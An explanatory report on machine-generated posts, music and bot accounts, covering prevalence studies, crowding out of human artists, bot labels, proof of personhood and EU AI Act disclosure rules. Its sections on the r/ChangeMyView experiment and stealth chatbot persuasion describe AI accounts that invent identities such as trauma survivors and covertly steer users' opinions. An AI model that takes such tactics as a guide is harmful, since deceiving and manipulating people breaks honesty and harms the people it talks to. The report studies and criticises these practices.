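*AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues, 2025), a study from AI Forensics, found AI imagery in about 25% of top search results on TikTok and about 4.9% on Instagram in June 2025. The Instagram counts for each country suggest an even lower share, since they add up to 19 of 690 results (2.8%). The most quoted figure, about a quarter for both platforms, is therefore right only for TikTok. Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues opened new accounts in Spain, Germany and Poland, searched for 13 hashtags on subjects such as history, health and Donald Trump, and examined the top 30 results. Two people judged each post from its pictures alone, without captions or labels.

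The researchers chose to study search results because a personal feed depends on what its owner has already watched. They chose some topics partly because AI images about them had gone viral, which probably raised the share of AI imagery in the results. The share still varied widely. AI imagery appeared in more than half the TikTok results for one Polish search about the Pope, but in under 3% of the Polish results about health.

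Machine-made videos may fill much of a new user's feed. In May 2026 Kapwing, which makes online video-editing software, opened a new TikTok account and judged 294 of the first 500 videos (59%) to be "AI slop". The same test on YouTube Shorts had found 104 (21%). Kapwing's *The TikTok AI Slop Report* counts any video with obvious AI visuals as slop, however good it is, along with low-quality compilations that use AI scripts and voices. One account is weak evidence, because TikTok shows newcomers broadly popular videos until it learns their tastes, and an established user's feed could look very different. The share of slop also varied by subject in Kapwing's larger count of 10,742 videos on popular tag pages. It was 57.4% in the children's category and 1.3% in fashion.

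Text is harder to judge by eye. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates, using detector results corrected for known errors, that 23–24% of web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and January 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. But the estimate covers web pages, not feeds, and a page nobody visits counts as much as a popular one.

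Label counts don't reliably show how much AI content a platform carries. In August 2026, when Rijsbosch and colleagues searched for words linked to public risks, 19% of the Instagram posts they found carried AI labels, compared with 11% on TikTok. A year earlier, AI Forensics had found the opposite order. AI content may have grown faster on Instagram, or Instagram may label more of it.

Most AI videos on TikTok come from accounts that post little else. Of the 140 different AI videos that Stanusch and colleagues found there, 121 came from accounts whose latest ten posts all used AI imagery. AI Forensics' *Prompt, Upload, Repeat* followed 354 such accounts for a month and counted more than 43,000 posts, mostly AI-made, with 4.5 billion views. The average was about 105,000 views per post, though a few hits may account for much of the total. Each account averaged about four posts a day, which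 a busy human creator could match. A daily cap on uploads would therefore have to be very low to affect the average account, and operators could get round it by opening more accounts.

### Deezer: half the uploads, a sliver of the listening

Deezer, a French music-streaming service, publishes figures for both uploads and listening. Its software checks new tracks for signs that they came from music generators such as Suno and Udio. Michigan Public (2025), Music Business Worldwide's *75,000 AI-generated tracks now flood Deezer daily* and Wendel (2026), in *AI music toggle lets users filter content*, give the figures for successive dates:

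| Date | Fully AI-generated tracks per day | Share of new tracks |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | nearly 30,000 | about 20% |
| January 2026 | 60,000 | 39% |
| April 2026 | nearly 75,000 | 44% |
| October 2026 | nearly 90,000 | more than 50% on peak days |

The software recognises only some generators, so it probably misses some tracks, and part of the rise may reflect better detection. Listening has not risen in step with uploads. AI tracks first passed half of daily uploads in July 2026 without noticeably affecting streams, according to Belfiore (2026) in *Deezer : plus de la moitié des titres soumis chaque jour sont générés*.

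In October, AI tracks accounted for 1–3% of streams on Deezer, but much of that came from fraudsters who inflate the play counts of tracks they have uploaded in order to collect royalties. Deezer found that up to 85% of the streams of AI tracks in 2025 were fraudulent, and it excludes such streams from payment. If 85% were still fraudulent in October, genuine listening to AI tracks would be 0.15–0.45% of all streams. The true share may be higher, because 85% is an upper figure from the year before.

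### Whether demotion explains the low listening

Deezer labels the AI tracks it detects and keeps them out of its algorithmic recommendations and editorial playlists. It did this to more than 42 million tracks between January 2025 and August 2026. If few people hear these tracks, that may be because Deezer doesn't promote them or because few people would have listened anyway.

There is a good case that demotion was hardly needed. Comparing uploads with streams exaggerates the failure of AI music, because uploads are all new while listeners can choose from decades of songs. Suppose new tracks by unknown artists draw 4% of all streams and AI makes half of those tracks. AI tracks would then get 2% of streams if listeners treated them the same as human ones. Manuel Moussallam, Deezer's head of research, told Michigan Public that his team had wondered whether the AI tracks were a new musical scene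 or a taste among young people, but that much of the music was essentially spam. Withholding royalties deters people who fake plays more than demotion does, because they don't need recommendations.

People seem to pick up AI music on services that recommend it. Wendel (2026) reports in *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* that nearly 57% of more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer from other services in October 2026 already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists. In a separate survey, 74% of streaming users thought they had none. Sound alone may not put people off, since 97% of participants in Deezer's 2025 survey could not tell AI songs from a real one in a blind test.

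The 57% is less dramatic than it sounds, because a large collection can easily contain at least one AI track. If each newcomer had 500 saved tracks and AI tracks were spread evenly among newcomers, the figure would be 57% even if only about one track in 600 were AI-made. Detection errors could also inflate the figure. Software that wrongly flagged one human track in 1,000 would report an AI track in 39% of such collections even if they contained none. Deezer also licenses its detector to other companies, so it gains if people think hidden AI music is common.

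Demotion probably has a large effect on the few tracks that could have caught on, as The Velvet Sundown did on Spotify, and none on the many that nobody would have found. Deezer could test this by recommending AI tracks to a random 1% of listeners and counting how often they skip or save them. Instead, by the end of 2026 it will let listeners switch off AI tracks in search results too.

### Whether AI content crowds out human creators

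The clearest evidence of crowding out comes from Pixiv, the Japanese art-sharing site. On 3 October 2022, Anlatan released NovelAI, an image generator that was unusually good at anime-style pictures but much less useful for comics, because it could not keep a character's hair and clothes the same from panel to panel. By November, AI made about 22% of new illustrations on Pixiv but only 4% of comics. Kim, Jin and Lee (2026), in *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, used that gap as a natural experiment, comparing the change in illustrators' uploads with the change in comic artists' uploads over the same months so that anything affecting the whole site would cancel out.

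Illustrators who did not use AI uploaded 10.1% fewer posts than if they had followed the comic artists' trend. Those who linked to paid subscriptions or other commercial pages cut back by 14.3%, and the drop was disproportionately large among the most productive 1%. Bookmarks per illustration also fell, which matters because artists sell subscriptions to people who notice their work.

Some artists may have left in protest rather than because they had lost viewers. To separate the two motives, Kim and colleagues compared artists by their main subject, such as Pokémon. Uploads and bookmarks fell more among artists whose subject had attracted more AI pictures, which competition explains more easily than protest alone. The most exposed illustrators also began to avoid tags that were popular with AI users and to draw a wider range of subjects. Kim and colleagues suggest separate pages for human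 and AI work, and limits on mass uploading.

Goldberg and Lam (2025), in *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, found crowding out too, but also a gain for the audience. They studied a large stock-image site that began accepting AI images in December 2022, except in categories where legal worries about brand names kept them out. Compared with those categories, the open ones changed as follows:

| Monthly measure | Change |
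|---|---|
| All active artists | up 88%, or about 940 |
| Artists who do not use AI | down 23%, or about 230 |
| New images | up 78%, or about 4,900 |
| Images sold | up 39% |
| Variety of images | up 28–35% |

Human artists made about 800 fewer images a month, so AI users must have added about 5,700. Sales rose more slowly than supply, so any one image became less likely to sell. Some niche subjects came to consist almost entirely of AI images. Yet buyers bought more images overall and paid the same for either kind. A measure of quality based on predicted sales also rose by about 2%.

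The stock-image site differs from a social feed in ways that favour this result. Its staff check every submission for technical quality and redundancy, sellers must disclose AI use, and buyers are looking for something particular. A feed has no such checks and chooses posts for people who aren't searching for anything. Pixiv is closer to a feed, but Kim and colleagues did not measure whether its viewers were better off. Both studies also begin in late 2022, when image generators were new and much weaker than they are now.

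*Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (Cao, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect that when some careful human creators leave, others will follow. Suppose careful human work is worth 10 to an audience and costs 7 to make, while AI work is worth 4 and costs almost nothing. If nobody can easily tell them apart, both earn the average. When 60% of the work is human, the average is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 4 = 7.6, and the careful creators cover their costs. When the human share falls to 40%, the average is 6.4, which is less than their costs, so they start to leave and the average falls further.

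The argument depends on platforms rewarding both kinds of work equally. Feeds rank by reactions, so if viewers watch the better video for longer, it still earns more. Cao's spiral is therefore most likely where viewers can't tell the difference in the first few seconds, as with a researched history video and one with invented facts.

### Whether feeds get worse and users leave

Møller, Romero and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Social Media*, tested how AI help affects conversation. They put 680 Americans into groups of five to discuss pets, the health benefits of oats, and universal basic income on a simulated forum. Some groups had no AI, and the others had one of four tools: a chat assistant, suggested replies, feedback on drafts, or conversation starters.

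Every tool made comments longer, and the conversation starters spread participation more evenly. But participants rated comments in the groups with the chat assistant or the starters as less informative and lower in quality, and every tool led to more "dislike" reactions. With three of the four tools, people also rated the replies they received lower. Suspicion may be part of the reason, because participants thought 38–44% of the others in the AI groups were using AI, compared with 14% in the groups without it. Ten-minute chats can't show whether people would get used to such comments or stop using the forum.

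Evidence that users leave is weaker and consists mostly of opinions. *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity* cites a June 2026 Gartner survey in which 49% of US consumers said generative AI had made content quality worse. In the Deezer survey, 54% expected AI to bring more low-quality, generic music. But people can complain about a feed and keep using it, and only the platforms can tell whether users who see more AI posts return less often.

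### Evidence of benefit

Machine-made material can also improve a feed. In August 2023 a large Asian short-video platform offered AI-written titles to about a million randomly chosen users. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *The Value of AI-Generated Metadata for UGC Platforms*, found that the offer increased the number of views long enough to count, usually at least seven seconds, by 1.6%. Where uploaders used the AI title, the increase was 7.1%.

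Viewers rarely notice titles on that platform, but its recommender system uses them to predict who might like a video. Before the experiment, only 61% of videos had one, and the gain came from adding titles to those that lacked them. On videos whose makers would have written a title anyway, the AI titles cut proper watches by about 38%. Titles that uploaders had heavily rewritten did best. The experiment supports letting people use AI to help with their posts, as the nurse does with her translations. It provides little evidence about wholly generated videos, because people had made the videos in the experiment.

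People also like some fully AI-generated posts. Stanusch and colleagues found that TikTok users shared AI videos about 1.15 times as often as other videos. The AI videos did not rank clearly higher in search, so higher placement alone does not explain their popularity.

### Why the EU's database can't settle it

Platforms already restrict a lot of AI material. Rijsbosch and colleagues examined the decisions that Instagram filed in the EU's public database between January 2025 and September 2026. Instagram had tagged 9.31% of these decisions "synthetic media", and 99.97% of the tagged decisions were removals or demotions. These figures cover only the decisions Instagram filed, so they don't show how often it leaves AI posts alone.

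The figure can't show that, because the tag doesn't indicate why a platform acted, and many labels may never reach the database. The 153 million decisions that Sekwenz counted have the same limits. Suppose Instagram labelled 990,000 AI posts and removed or demoted 10,000 others for fraud or nudity. If Instagram didn't report the labels, the database would contain only the 10,000, and restrictions would make up 100% of the entries even though Instagram had labelled 99% of the posts without restricting them. Only Instagram and X, of the four platforms in the audit, seem to use the tag.

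### The missing measurement

Nobody outside the companies knows how much of their time in ordinary feeds people spend on machine-generated posts, or what replaces those posts when a platform shows fewer of them. Throttling would do little for human creators if the posts displace other mass-produced clips, but the case for it is much stronger if they displace posts from friends and small creators.

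A platform could demote AI posts for a random 1% of users and record whether those users watch more, hide fewer posts and return more often. Measuring whether AI posts crowd out human creators would take a second experiment, because creators would still face the unchanged feeds of the other 99%. The platform would have to demote AI posts in some subjects or countries but not in others for several months, then compare how much people post in each, much as Kim and colleagues compared illustrators with comic artists.

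Outside researchers can't easily measure what machine-made posts do to feeds. Rijsbosch and colleagues had to collect posts through new accounts because platforms leave AI labels out of the data they offer researchers. Even with the labels, researchers would need to know how long real people spent on each post, and the platforms hold that information.

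## Automated accounts that pass as people

Readers can learn from a label that AI made a post, but not who is talking to them. An account's owner can follow every rule about AI content and still deceive people by letting software post as an invented person. Many automated accounts deceive nobody, though, and a platform that treated them all as deceptive would lose the useful ones.

### Four tests

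A test based only on whether the audience thinks it is hearing a person covers too many accounts. Olivia Taters, a Twitter bot that talked like a teenage girl, probably fooled some of the people who replied to it, but they lost only a minute of their time. Readers also differ in how easily they are fooled, so a workable rule would depend on what an ordinary reader would conclude from the profile and the posts.

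A narrower test adds a second condition, that the reader would act differently if she learned that the account was not a person. Someone who finds out that software posted a storm warning would still bring in the garden chairs, but someone who turned against a reading programme because a teacher had watched it fail for thirty years would want to reconsider if that teacher turned out to be software.

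Automated accounts that pretend to be independent of each other can also mislead readers, because people reasonably treat agreement among strangers as evidence. Suppose parents who have studied a school plan object to a bad plan 60% of the time and to a good one 40% of the time. One objection multiplies the odds that the plan is bad by 0.6 ÷ 0.4, or 1.5. Ten independent objections multiply them by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, so a reader who started at even odds should become 98% sure the plan is bad. If one operator wrote all ten, they count as one opinion at most, and she should be no more than 60% sure.

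The last candidate test is whether somebody profits or seeks votes. California's bot law uses it, and outsiders can often check it. But it matches deception only loosely, since an openly artificial influencer can sell handbags, and a person can run a fake account out of spite or curiosity.

| Example | Do readers think they are hearing a person? | Would the truth change what they do? | Does the owner fake several independent voices? | Does somebody seek money or votes? |
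|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather-alert bot | No, because the profile identifies it as automated | No, because the warning comes from forecasters either way | No | No |
| The nurse's translated post | Yes, and they are right | No | No | No |
| Labelled AI influencer | No, though followers who message her may think a person is replying | Sometimes, for example if she vouches for a face cream | Only if the agency runs other accounts that praise her | Yes, openly |
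| Fake retired teacher | Yes, and they are wrong | Yes, when he argues from his years in the classroom | Only if the operator has other accounts in the same debate | Perhaps, if a school vote is coming |

A weather bot would be harmless even if its owner forgot to mark the profile as automated, because readers who might picture a person typing the alerts would not act any differently. But readers of an automated account posing as a teacher use his supposed life as evidence, and that evidence is false.

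An account deceives people in a way that matters when they wrongly take it for a person and rely on that belief. Faking independent voices is a separate deception, which one person could commit by running ten accounts by hand. A platform can decide which cases to deal with first partly by whether money or votes are at stake.

### The experiment on r/ChangeMyView

The best-documented case of undisclosed debaters comes from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit community of almost four million people. Members post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a reply changes the poster's mind, the poster awards it a "delta". Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich secretly entered these debates with accounts that posted AI-written replies. They described their method in *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), a draft without their names on it:

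1. A language model filtered out posts that nobody could answer without knowing about events after 2023.
2. The researchers randomly assigned each remaining post to one of three treatments. In the "generic" treatment, the models saw only the post. In the "personalised" one, another model first read the poster's last 100 posts and comments and guessed the person's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics. In the "community aligned" one, the writer was a model trained on older comments that had won deltas.
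3. The models drafted 16 replies, and another model chose the best in a knockout tournament.
4. A researcher checked the winner for harmful content, and the account posted it, usually after a delay of around 15 minutes.

The accounts replied to 1,061 posts. The researchers dropped those that later disappeared from the site, which left 478:

| Who replied | Share of replies that won a delta | 95% confidence interval |
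|---|---|---|
| AI, personalised | 18% | 13–25% |
| AI, generic | 17% | 12–23% |
| AI, community aligned | 9% | 5–14% |
| Ordinary human users | 3% | 2–3% |

Generic replies did about as well as those personalised with guesses about the poster. The AI accounts seem to have done far better than people, but the gap is hard to interpret. The human figure is based on ordinary replies, including hasty ones, while each AI reply was chosen over 15 others before it was posted. The researchers also discarded more than half of their posts and do not explain whether they treated the human replies the same way.

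The overall totals give a lower success rate. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports 1,783 comments and 137 deltas, or 7.7%. That is still well above the human figure, though the totals presumably include replies to posts that later disappeared.

### The invented lives

Some of the accounts claimed false identities while arguing. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* quotes one that claimed to be a male survivor of statutory rape, and another that wrote "as a Black man" while criticising the Black Lives Matter movement. A third claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter. According to The Decoder, others posed as doctors, lawyers and veterans, and one claimed to have been a surrogate mother to argue against a ban on paid surrogacy.

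Reddit allowed the moderators to release an archive of the comments, and *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) coded all 1,532 of them. In 657 (43%), the account claimed an identity, such as a profession or a past trauma. About 65% appealed to personal experience, while only 4% cited formal credentials. Appeals to personal experience are hard to challenge on a pseudonymous forum, because strangers can ask for a source but can hardly ask a rape survivor for proof.

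Nobody knows how much these inventions helped. Jaidka and Ahmed studied the wording of the comments, not whether they succeeded, and the archive does not show which treatment produced which comment. The experiment also had no treatment in which accounts admitted to being AI or argued without a false biography. The experiment shows that undisclosed AI accounts could win arguments in this forum, but it does not show that they won because people thought they were human.

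One commenter on Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) asked why it mattered that AI had written the replies, since any effect came from the words and everyone on Reddit uses a pseudonym. This is a fair point about replies that relied on logic or published facts, but not about those that relied on personal experience. These accounts made up the experiences they described, while a pseudonym only hides who had them.

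### The reaction

The experiment broke the community's rule against AI-generated comments and, in the moderators' view, Reddit's rule against misleading impersonation. An identical account might break no rules on a forum without such bans.

The researchers contacted the moderators on 17 March 2025, after finishing the study, and the moderators told the community on 26 April. The researchers admitted breaking the rule but argued that the subject was important enough to justify it, and that disclosing the use of AI in the comments would have made the study impractical. The moderators replied that OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum's debates without deceiving anyone.

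Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the study "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". Sara Gilbert, who directs a research lab on online communities at Cornell University, worried that people who suspect they are arguing with bots may stop taking part in the forum. Genuine survivors who post there also have reason to fear that readers will now doubt them.

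Reddit banned the accounts. Its chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the project "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and promised formal legal demands, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. The same article reproduces the researchers' instruction to the model that profiled users, in which they falsely stated that those users had consented and that the model need not worry about ethics or privacy. The researchers later apologised and decided not to publish.

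Responsibility for the experiment is still in dispute. According to the draft, the university's ethics committee approved the study. The university says the committee called the plan "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules, but that this advice was not binding. According to Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*, the university also says the lead researcher left in September 2024, before the experiment started. The moderators say the university still gave the principal investigator a formal warning.

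The researchers wrote that no user had ever suggested that the comments might be AI-generated. Reddit told Research Live (*Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*) that it had identified most of the accounts before the disclosure. These claims could both be true, since a company can see patterns of account behaviour that readers cannot. But the accounts posted more than 1,500 comments in four months, so Reddit's detection did not stop them quickly.

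### How far the persuasion figures travel

People on r/ChangeMyView ask strangers to change their minds, which makes them unusually easy to persuade. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) describes a field experiment in a more ordinary setting, in which participants used a chatbot for eight weeks. For some of them, the researchers secretly told the chatbot to argue against the person's view on universal basic income whenever the subject could come up naturally, such as in a conversation about the economy. Others used an unmodified chatbot, and at the end a random subset of this group had a single openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

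Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while the one open conversation moved them by 0.36. The hidden campaign would shift an average person from the 50th percentile of opinion to about the 51st, and the open conversation would shift her to about the 64th.

These participants knew they were using a chatbot but did not know its purpose, so the result does not directly show what a fake person could do. It does suggest that anyone who has to avoid suspicion loses much of their influence. The fake retired teacher is similarly limited because he has to sound like a neighbour with other things on his mind. He could still do damage without converting many people, by making an unpopular opinion look common or making real parents distrust one another.

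### Fake admirers and other networks

In July 2026 WIRED reported that "more than two dozen" apparently AI-generated men on Instagram were promoting Goose, a new gay dating app. Gay Express' *Investigation Raises Questions About AI Profiles On Gay Dating App* reports that the magazine's evidence included profile pictures it rated as AI-generated with over 90% confidence, little account activity, and odd ratios of followers to accounts followed.

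*Dating App Cofounder Bails After Scandal Over Using Fake AI-Generated Influencers* (Landymore, 2026) describes accounts that approached men directly, either by private message or by adding them to "Close Friends" stories, which only selected people can see. One man told WIRED that he thought he was talking to "just a normal gay guy" until the account invited him to join a select network on the dating app Goose. At one point Goose ranked fourth among lifestyle apps in Apple's App Store.

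Goose rejected the accusation. In The Advocate's *Is Goose, the Grindr alternative, using fake AI-generated dates*, a spokesperson says that the team "hand-picked every person who received an invite" and keeps fake profiles off the app. That reply is about the app's members and doesn't address who ran the Instagram accounts. WIRED had also found an account tied to co-founder David Aliagas that advertised paid "ambassador" roles and offered money for "finstas", or secondary Instagram accounts. The other co-founder, Derek Chadwick, left in August over what he called a difference of vision. According to The Advocate's *Founder of queer dating app Goose quits after AI controversy* (2026), nobody knows whether the report influenced him.

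If WIRED is right, the accounts fail all four tests. The men believed they were talking to a person, and whether the attractive stranger exists matters a great deal to somebody choosing a dating app. The accounts also looked like many separate enthusiasts, and they served a business. They fail the tests whether or not they were automated. Hired people may have typed the messages behind the generated faces, so a rule that covered only software-run accounts could miss them.

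Graphika, a company that investigates online networks, found a larger operation of a similar kind. Its report *Fauxmantic Overtures* describes accounts on several platforms that used AI-made or AI-enhanced pictures and videos of invented singles to steer people to 26 dating websites aimed at groups such as older people or wealthy singles. People who signed up risked losing fees and control of their personal data. Graphika calls this a scam, and platforms could remove it under their existing rules.

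Networks with political aims are harder to judge because each comment can be lawful and polite. According to threat reports that Jaidka and Ahmed cite, some attempts to use language models for covert influence have failed to gain much of an audience. That is mildly reassuring, but investigators can only count the campaigns they detect.

### Labels that bot owners choose to add

The simplest account-level remedy is a bot label. X, Bluesky and Mastodon all let owners mark an account as automated. On X, the label also names the account of whoever runs the bot, so readers know whom to complain to. On Mastodon, the owner ticks a box in the profile settings.

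These labels suit the weather bot, whose owner has nothing to hide and gains a little credibility from being open, but they do nothing about the fake teacher, whose operator will not add one. The operator may even benefit from other bots' labels if the implied authenticity effect applies to accounts as well as pictures.

Reddit and Instagram have gone further. Reddit labels permitted automated accounts and can require a suspicious account to show that a human runs it. Instagram limits the reach of unlabelled AI personas by removing their profiles from recommendations. Net Influencer reports that this rule followed growing scrutiny of cases like Goose. Yet it would have barely affected the Goose accounts, because they found their targets through private messages. Against that method, a platform would do better to limit how many strangers a new account can contact, whether or not its face is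 AI-generated.

### Whether a bot label changes how people respond

Researchers have tested labels on posts far more often than labels on accounts. The closest test concerns chatbots. In July 2026 Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults talk with a chatbot that argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign. Everyone got the same chatbot, but the participants saw different notices:

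| Notice | Average shift towards the policy (100-point scale) |
|---|---|
| None | 12.6 points |
| "AI-generated" label before and during the chat | 13.1 points |
| The same label, plus the chatbot's aim and its actual instructions | 6.3 points |

The AI label made practically no difference, although 97.8% of those who saw it remembered it. People already knew they were talking to an AI chatbot. Even without a label, 98–99% said so, and nearly 30% wrongly remembered seeing a label.

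Revealing the chatbot's purpose halved its persuasive effect. Participants who read its instructions, which included an order to conceal the goal, argued back more, found the conversation more manipulative, thought worse of the campaign, and wanted stronger penalties for it. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr chose policies on which chatbots had previously been unusually persuasive, and they can't separate the effect of revealing the goal from the effect of revealing the order to hide it.

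Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also caution that their results do not settle the value of labels in feeds, where people may not know that a machine is involved. A label on the fake teacher would tell his readers something new, so it could matter more than labels did in their study. They also cite some contrary evidence from Boissin and colleagues, who found that a conversation with an AI persuaded people about equally well whether they thought they were talking to a machine or a person. But those conversations tried to talk people out of conspiracy theories, and a factual rebuttal does not depend on who the speaker claims to be.

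Given the difference between the two notices, platforms would probably help readers more with a label that names the operator and purpose, such as "Automated account run by a campaign against the school plan", than with the word "automated" alone.

### Checking that a person is there

Because deceivers don't label themselves, platforms have begun to ask accounts for proof that a human is behind them. What that proof is worth depends on the kind of check:

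| Check | What it shows | What a deceiver can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Confirming that a person is present, for example with a fingerprint on a phone | Somebody was holding the device at that moment | Pass the check and hand the account back to software, or repeat it for many accounts |
| Proof of personhood | One real person stands behind the account and has no other on the platform | Rent other people's proofs, or lie about his life |
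| Checking a claimed identity, such as a teaching record | The person is who he claims to be | Very little, but honest users lose their anonymity |

The r/ChangeMyView accounts show why simply checking that a person is present is a weak test. A researcher reviewed every comment before it was posted, so someone was always available to press a finger to a phone. By a strict definition the accounts were not fully automated, and the draft calls them "semi-automated". A careful operator could cheaply arrange the same thing.

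Proof of personhood is more ambitious. It aims to show that an account belongs to a real person who has only one, without revealing which person. In a typical design:

1. An issuer checks that an applicant is a living person who has not enrolled before, by inspecting a passport or scanning a face or iris.
2. The applicant's phone creates a secret number and keeps it. The issuer adds a scrambled version of it to a list of valid credentials.
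3. When the person opens an account, the phone sends the platform a zero-knowledge proof. This is a calculation that convinces the platform that the phone holds one of the secrets on the list, but not which one.
4. The phone also sends a code computed from the secret and the platform's name. The same person always produces the same code on that platform, so it can refuse a second account. Other platforms get different codes, so companies can't use them to link one person's accounts.

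This would partly answer the anonymity objection to bot rules, because the woman who criticises her employer could show that she is a person without giving her name.

The privacy risk moves to enrolment, when the issuer has to see a document or part of the body. World, a project that Sam Altman of OpenAI co-founded, issues credentials to people who let a device called the Orb photograph their irises. In March 2024 Spain's data protection authority ordered World to stop collecting this data in Spain. A careless issuer could leak the data it gathers, and a government that ran the scheme could refuse credentials to people it disliked. Users would also have to trust that their phones send only the proof.

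A strict credential requirement would also shut out people who have no passport or recent phone, live far from an enrolment site, or will not let a company scan their eyes. If they made up 2% of a platform's 500 million users, it would shut out 10 million people, many of them poor or already wary of the authorities. A platform could reduce this number by letting anyone post and asking for a credential only above some limit, such as 50 messages a day to strangers. The weather bot could have a separate licence in its owner's name.

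Credentials would mainly make it more expensive to fake a crowd. If people could rent a credential for $20, someone running 300 accounts that pose as parents would have to pay $6,000 for what is now almost free. That would deter an individual with a grievance, but probably not a company with a contract at stake.

The fake retired teacher's account would need only one credential, and its operator could use his own. The platform would correctly conclude that a real person was behind the account, even if a language model wrote every post. To catch the lie, the platform would have to check the claimed teaching record, and it could not fairly do that without also checking every real teacher who posts under a pseudonym.

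## Disclosure laws in Europe and Asia

Instagram, Spotify and LinkedIn can drop their own rules on machine-generated posts at any time, but some governments now require disclosure by law. Such a law can place the duty on the company that made the AI tool, the person who posts, or the platform. The European Union, China, India and South Korea have each chosen a different combination.

A harmless post makes the differences easier to see. Suppose a hobbyist generates a realistic video of people walking through an outdoor market that never existed and posts it for fun. Nobody loses anything by believing the market is real.

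### Who must act under the EU's AI Act

Article 50 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, has applied since 2 August 2026. Three of its duties affect social media:

- A "provider", roughly a company or person that offers an AI system under its own name, must design any system that converses with people so that they know it is an AI.
- A provider whose system generates or alters images, video, audio or text must mark the output in a form that software can read, and must offer a way to detect the mark.
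- A "deployer", meaning anyone who uses an AI system professionally, must visibly disclose deepfakes and some AI-written texts on matters of public interest.

Article 50 requires openness about AI but does not restrict what people use it for, as the law firm Paul Weiss notes. It has no rule on how widely a platform may spread a post.

The European Commission explains in its July 2026 guidelines that a platform that only hosts other people's posts is not a deployer and has no liability under the EU AI Act. The Commission "strongly encouraged" platforms to preserve marks and labels but does not require them to. A platform has duties under Article 50 only for its own AI, such as an image generator it offers to users.

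The EU's AI Act exempts personal, non-professional use from its disclosure duty, and the European Commission's examples of such use include private people who make deepfakes and share them on social media. Companies that provide video generators must still mark the videos their tools produce, but viewers may not see a label unless the platform reads the mark and acts on it.

The exemption ends when posting becomes a source of income, because the Commission counts any activity that regularly brings a person an economic benefit as professional. A creator who earns advertising money from the same market video would have to label it. The distinction has little to do with harm. A florist would have to label a harmless market scene. An unpaid user with a million followers could post a fake video of a flood without breaching Article 50, though other laws might still apply.

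### A wide definition of "deepfake"

The Act's definition of a deepfake covers only media that resembles "existing" people, objects, places, entities or events. Read literally, this would exclude a depiction of an invented market. The Commission interprets "existing" to include anything that could plausibly exist, because a realistic invention can deceive people just as a copy can. It gives a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower and mice arguing about cheese as examples of what the definition does not cover.

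This reading brings EU law close to the realism test that Instagram and TikTok use. It also covers the labelled AI influencer, since the Commission counts realistic AI personas as "persons". But the guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say. A company fined over an invented market could argue that the Commission has ignored the word "existing" in the definition.

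Whether a video falsely appears authentic also depends on its likely audience. A deployer must consider children, older people and others who may be easier to mislead, and content can count as a deepfake even if it would fool only them. This makes more videos on public platforms count as deepfakes. Small edits, such as removing a passer-by from the background, usually do not turn a real picture into a deepfake.

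Makers of evidently artistic, satirical or fictional works must still disclose deepfakes, but they can do so in the credits or the description, where the disclosure does not spoil the work. The Commission interprets this category strictly. A video that only shows off a sponsored product, with a synthetic influencer testing it, does not qualify, so the agency behind the fashion account would need an ordinary label on that kind of post.

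An ordinary label must be clear the first time a person sees the content, and a notice hidden under layers of menus is not enough. The Commission lets professional creators rely on a platform's labelling tool if the tool produces a clear disclosure, but they remain responsible for the result. Instagram shows many of its AI labels only in the description, so a creator who used its tool correctly could still break the law.

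### AI-written text on matters of public interest

Deployers must also label AI-generated or AI-altered text that they publish to inform the public about matters of public interest. The Commission interprets this broadly too, to include opinions as well as facts, and topics such as politics, public services, health and consumer safety. AI-written novels and most advertising copy need no label.

One of the European Commission's examples of text that needs a label is a storm warning that an AI writes for a meteorological institute's social media profile. Posts from a weather bot that copies forecasters' words need no label because no AI wrote them. If the bot's owner let a language model rewrite the warnings, each would need a label unless a person checked it first and somebody took responsibility for publishing it.

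That exception has two conditions:

1. A person with relevant knowledge reviews the substance of the text, which includes checking the facts, or a responsible editor exercises real control over it. A spelling check or a quick approval does not count, and any substantive AI rewriting afterwards cancels the exception.
2. A person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for the text, and their identity and contact details are easy for the public to find.

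The second condition matters for people who post anonymously. If the nurse posts about her ward in her own time and earns nothing from it, the personal-use exemption covers her. If the account starts to bring in regular income, the exemption may no longer apply, and her posts about hospital conditions probably concern the public interest. The Commission lists a human-reviewed AI translation as an example of the exception, which suggests that an unreviewed one needs a label. She could review her own translations, but to use the exception she would also have to publish contact details, which she may not want to do if she criticises her employer.

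The guidelines are more lenient toward her on machine-readable marks, because the Commission treats AI translation as standard editing, which providers need not mark. It also exempts synthetic voices that let people with disabilities communicate, so EU law is more lenient toward the man who lost his voice than Instagram's rule is.

### Bots that talk to people

AI bots on social networks come under the first duty. The guidelines go further for AI agents, meaning systems that carry out tasks for someone. An agent should disclose that it is an AI and on whose behalf it is acting. A similar notice worked in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's chatbot experiment, where a plain AI label did not.

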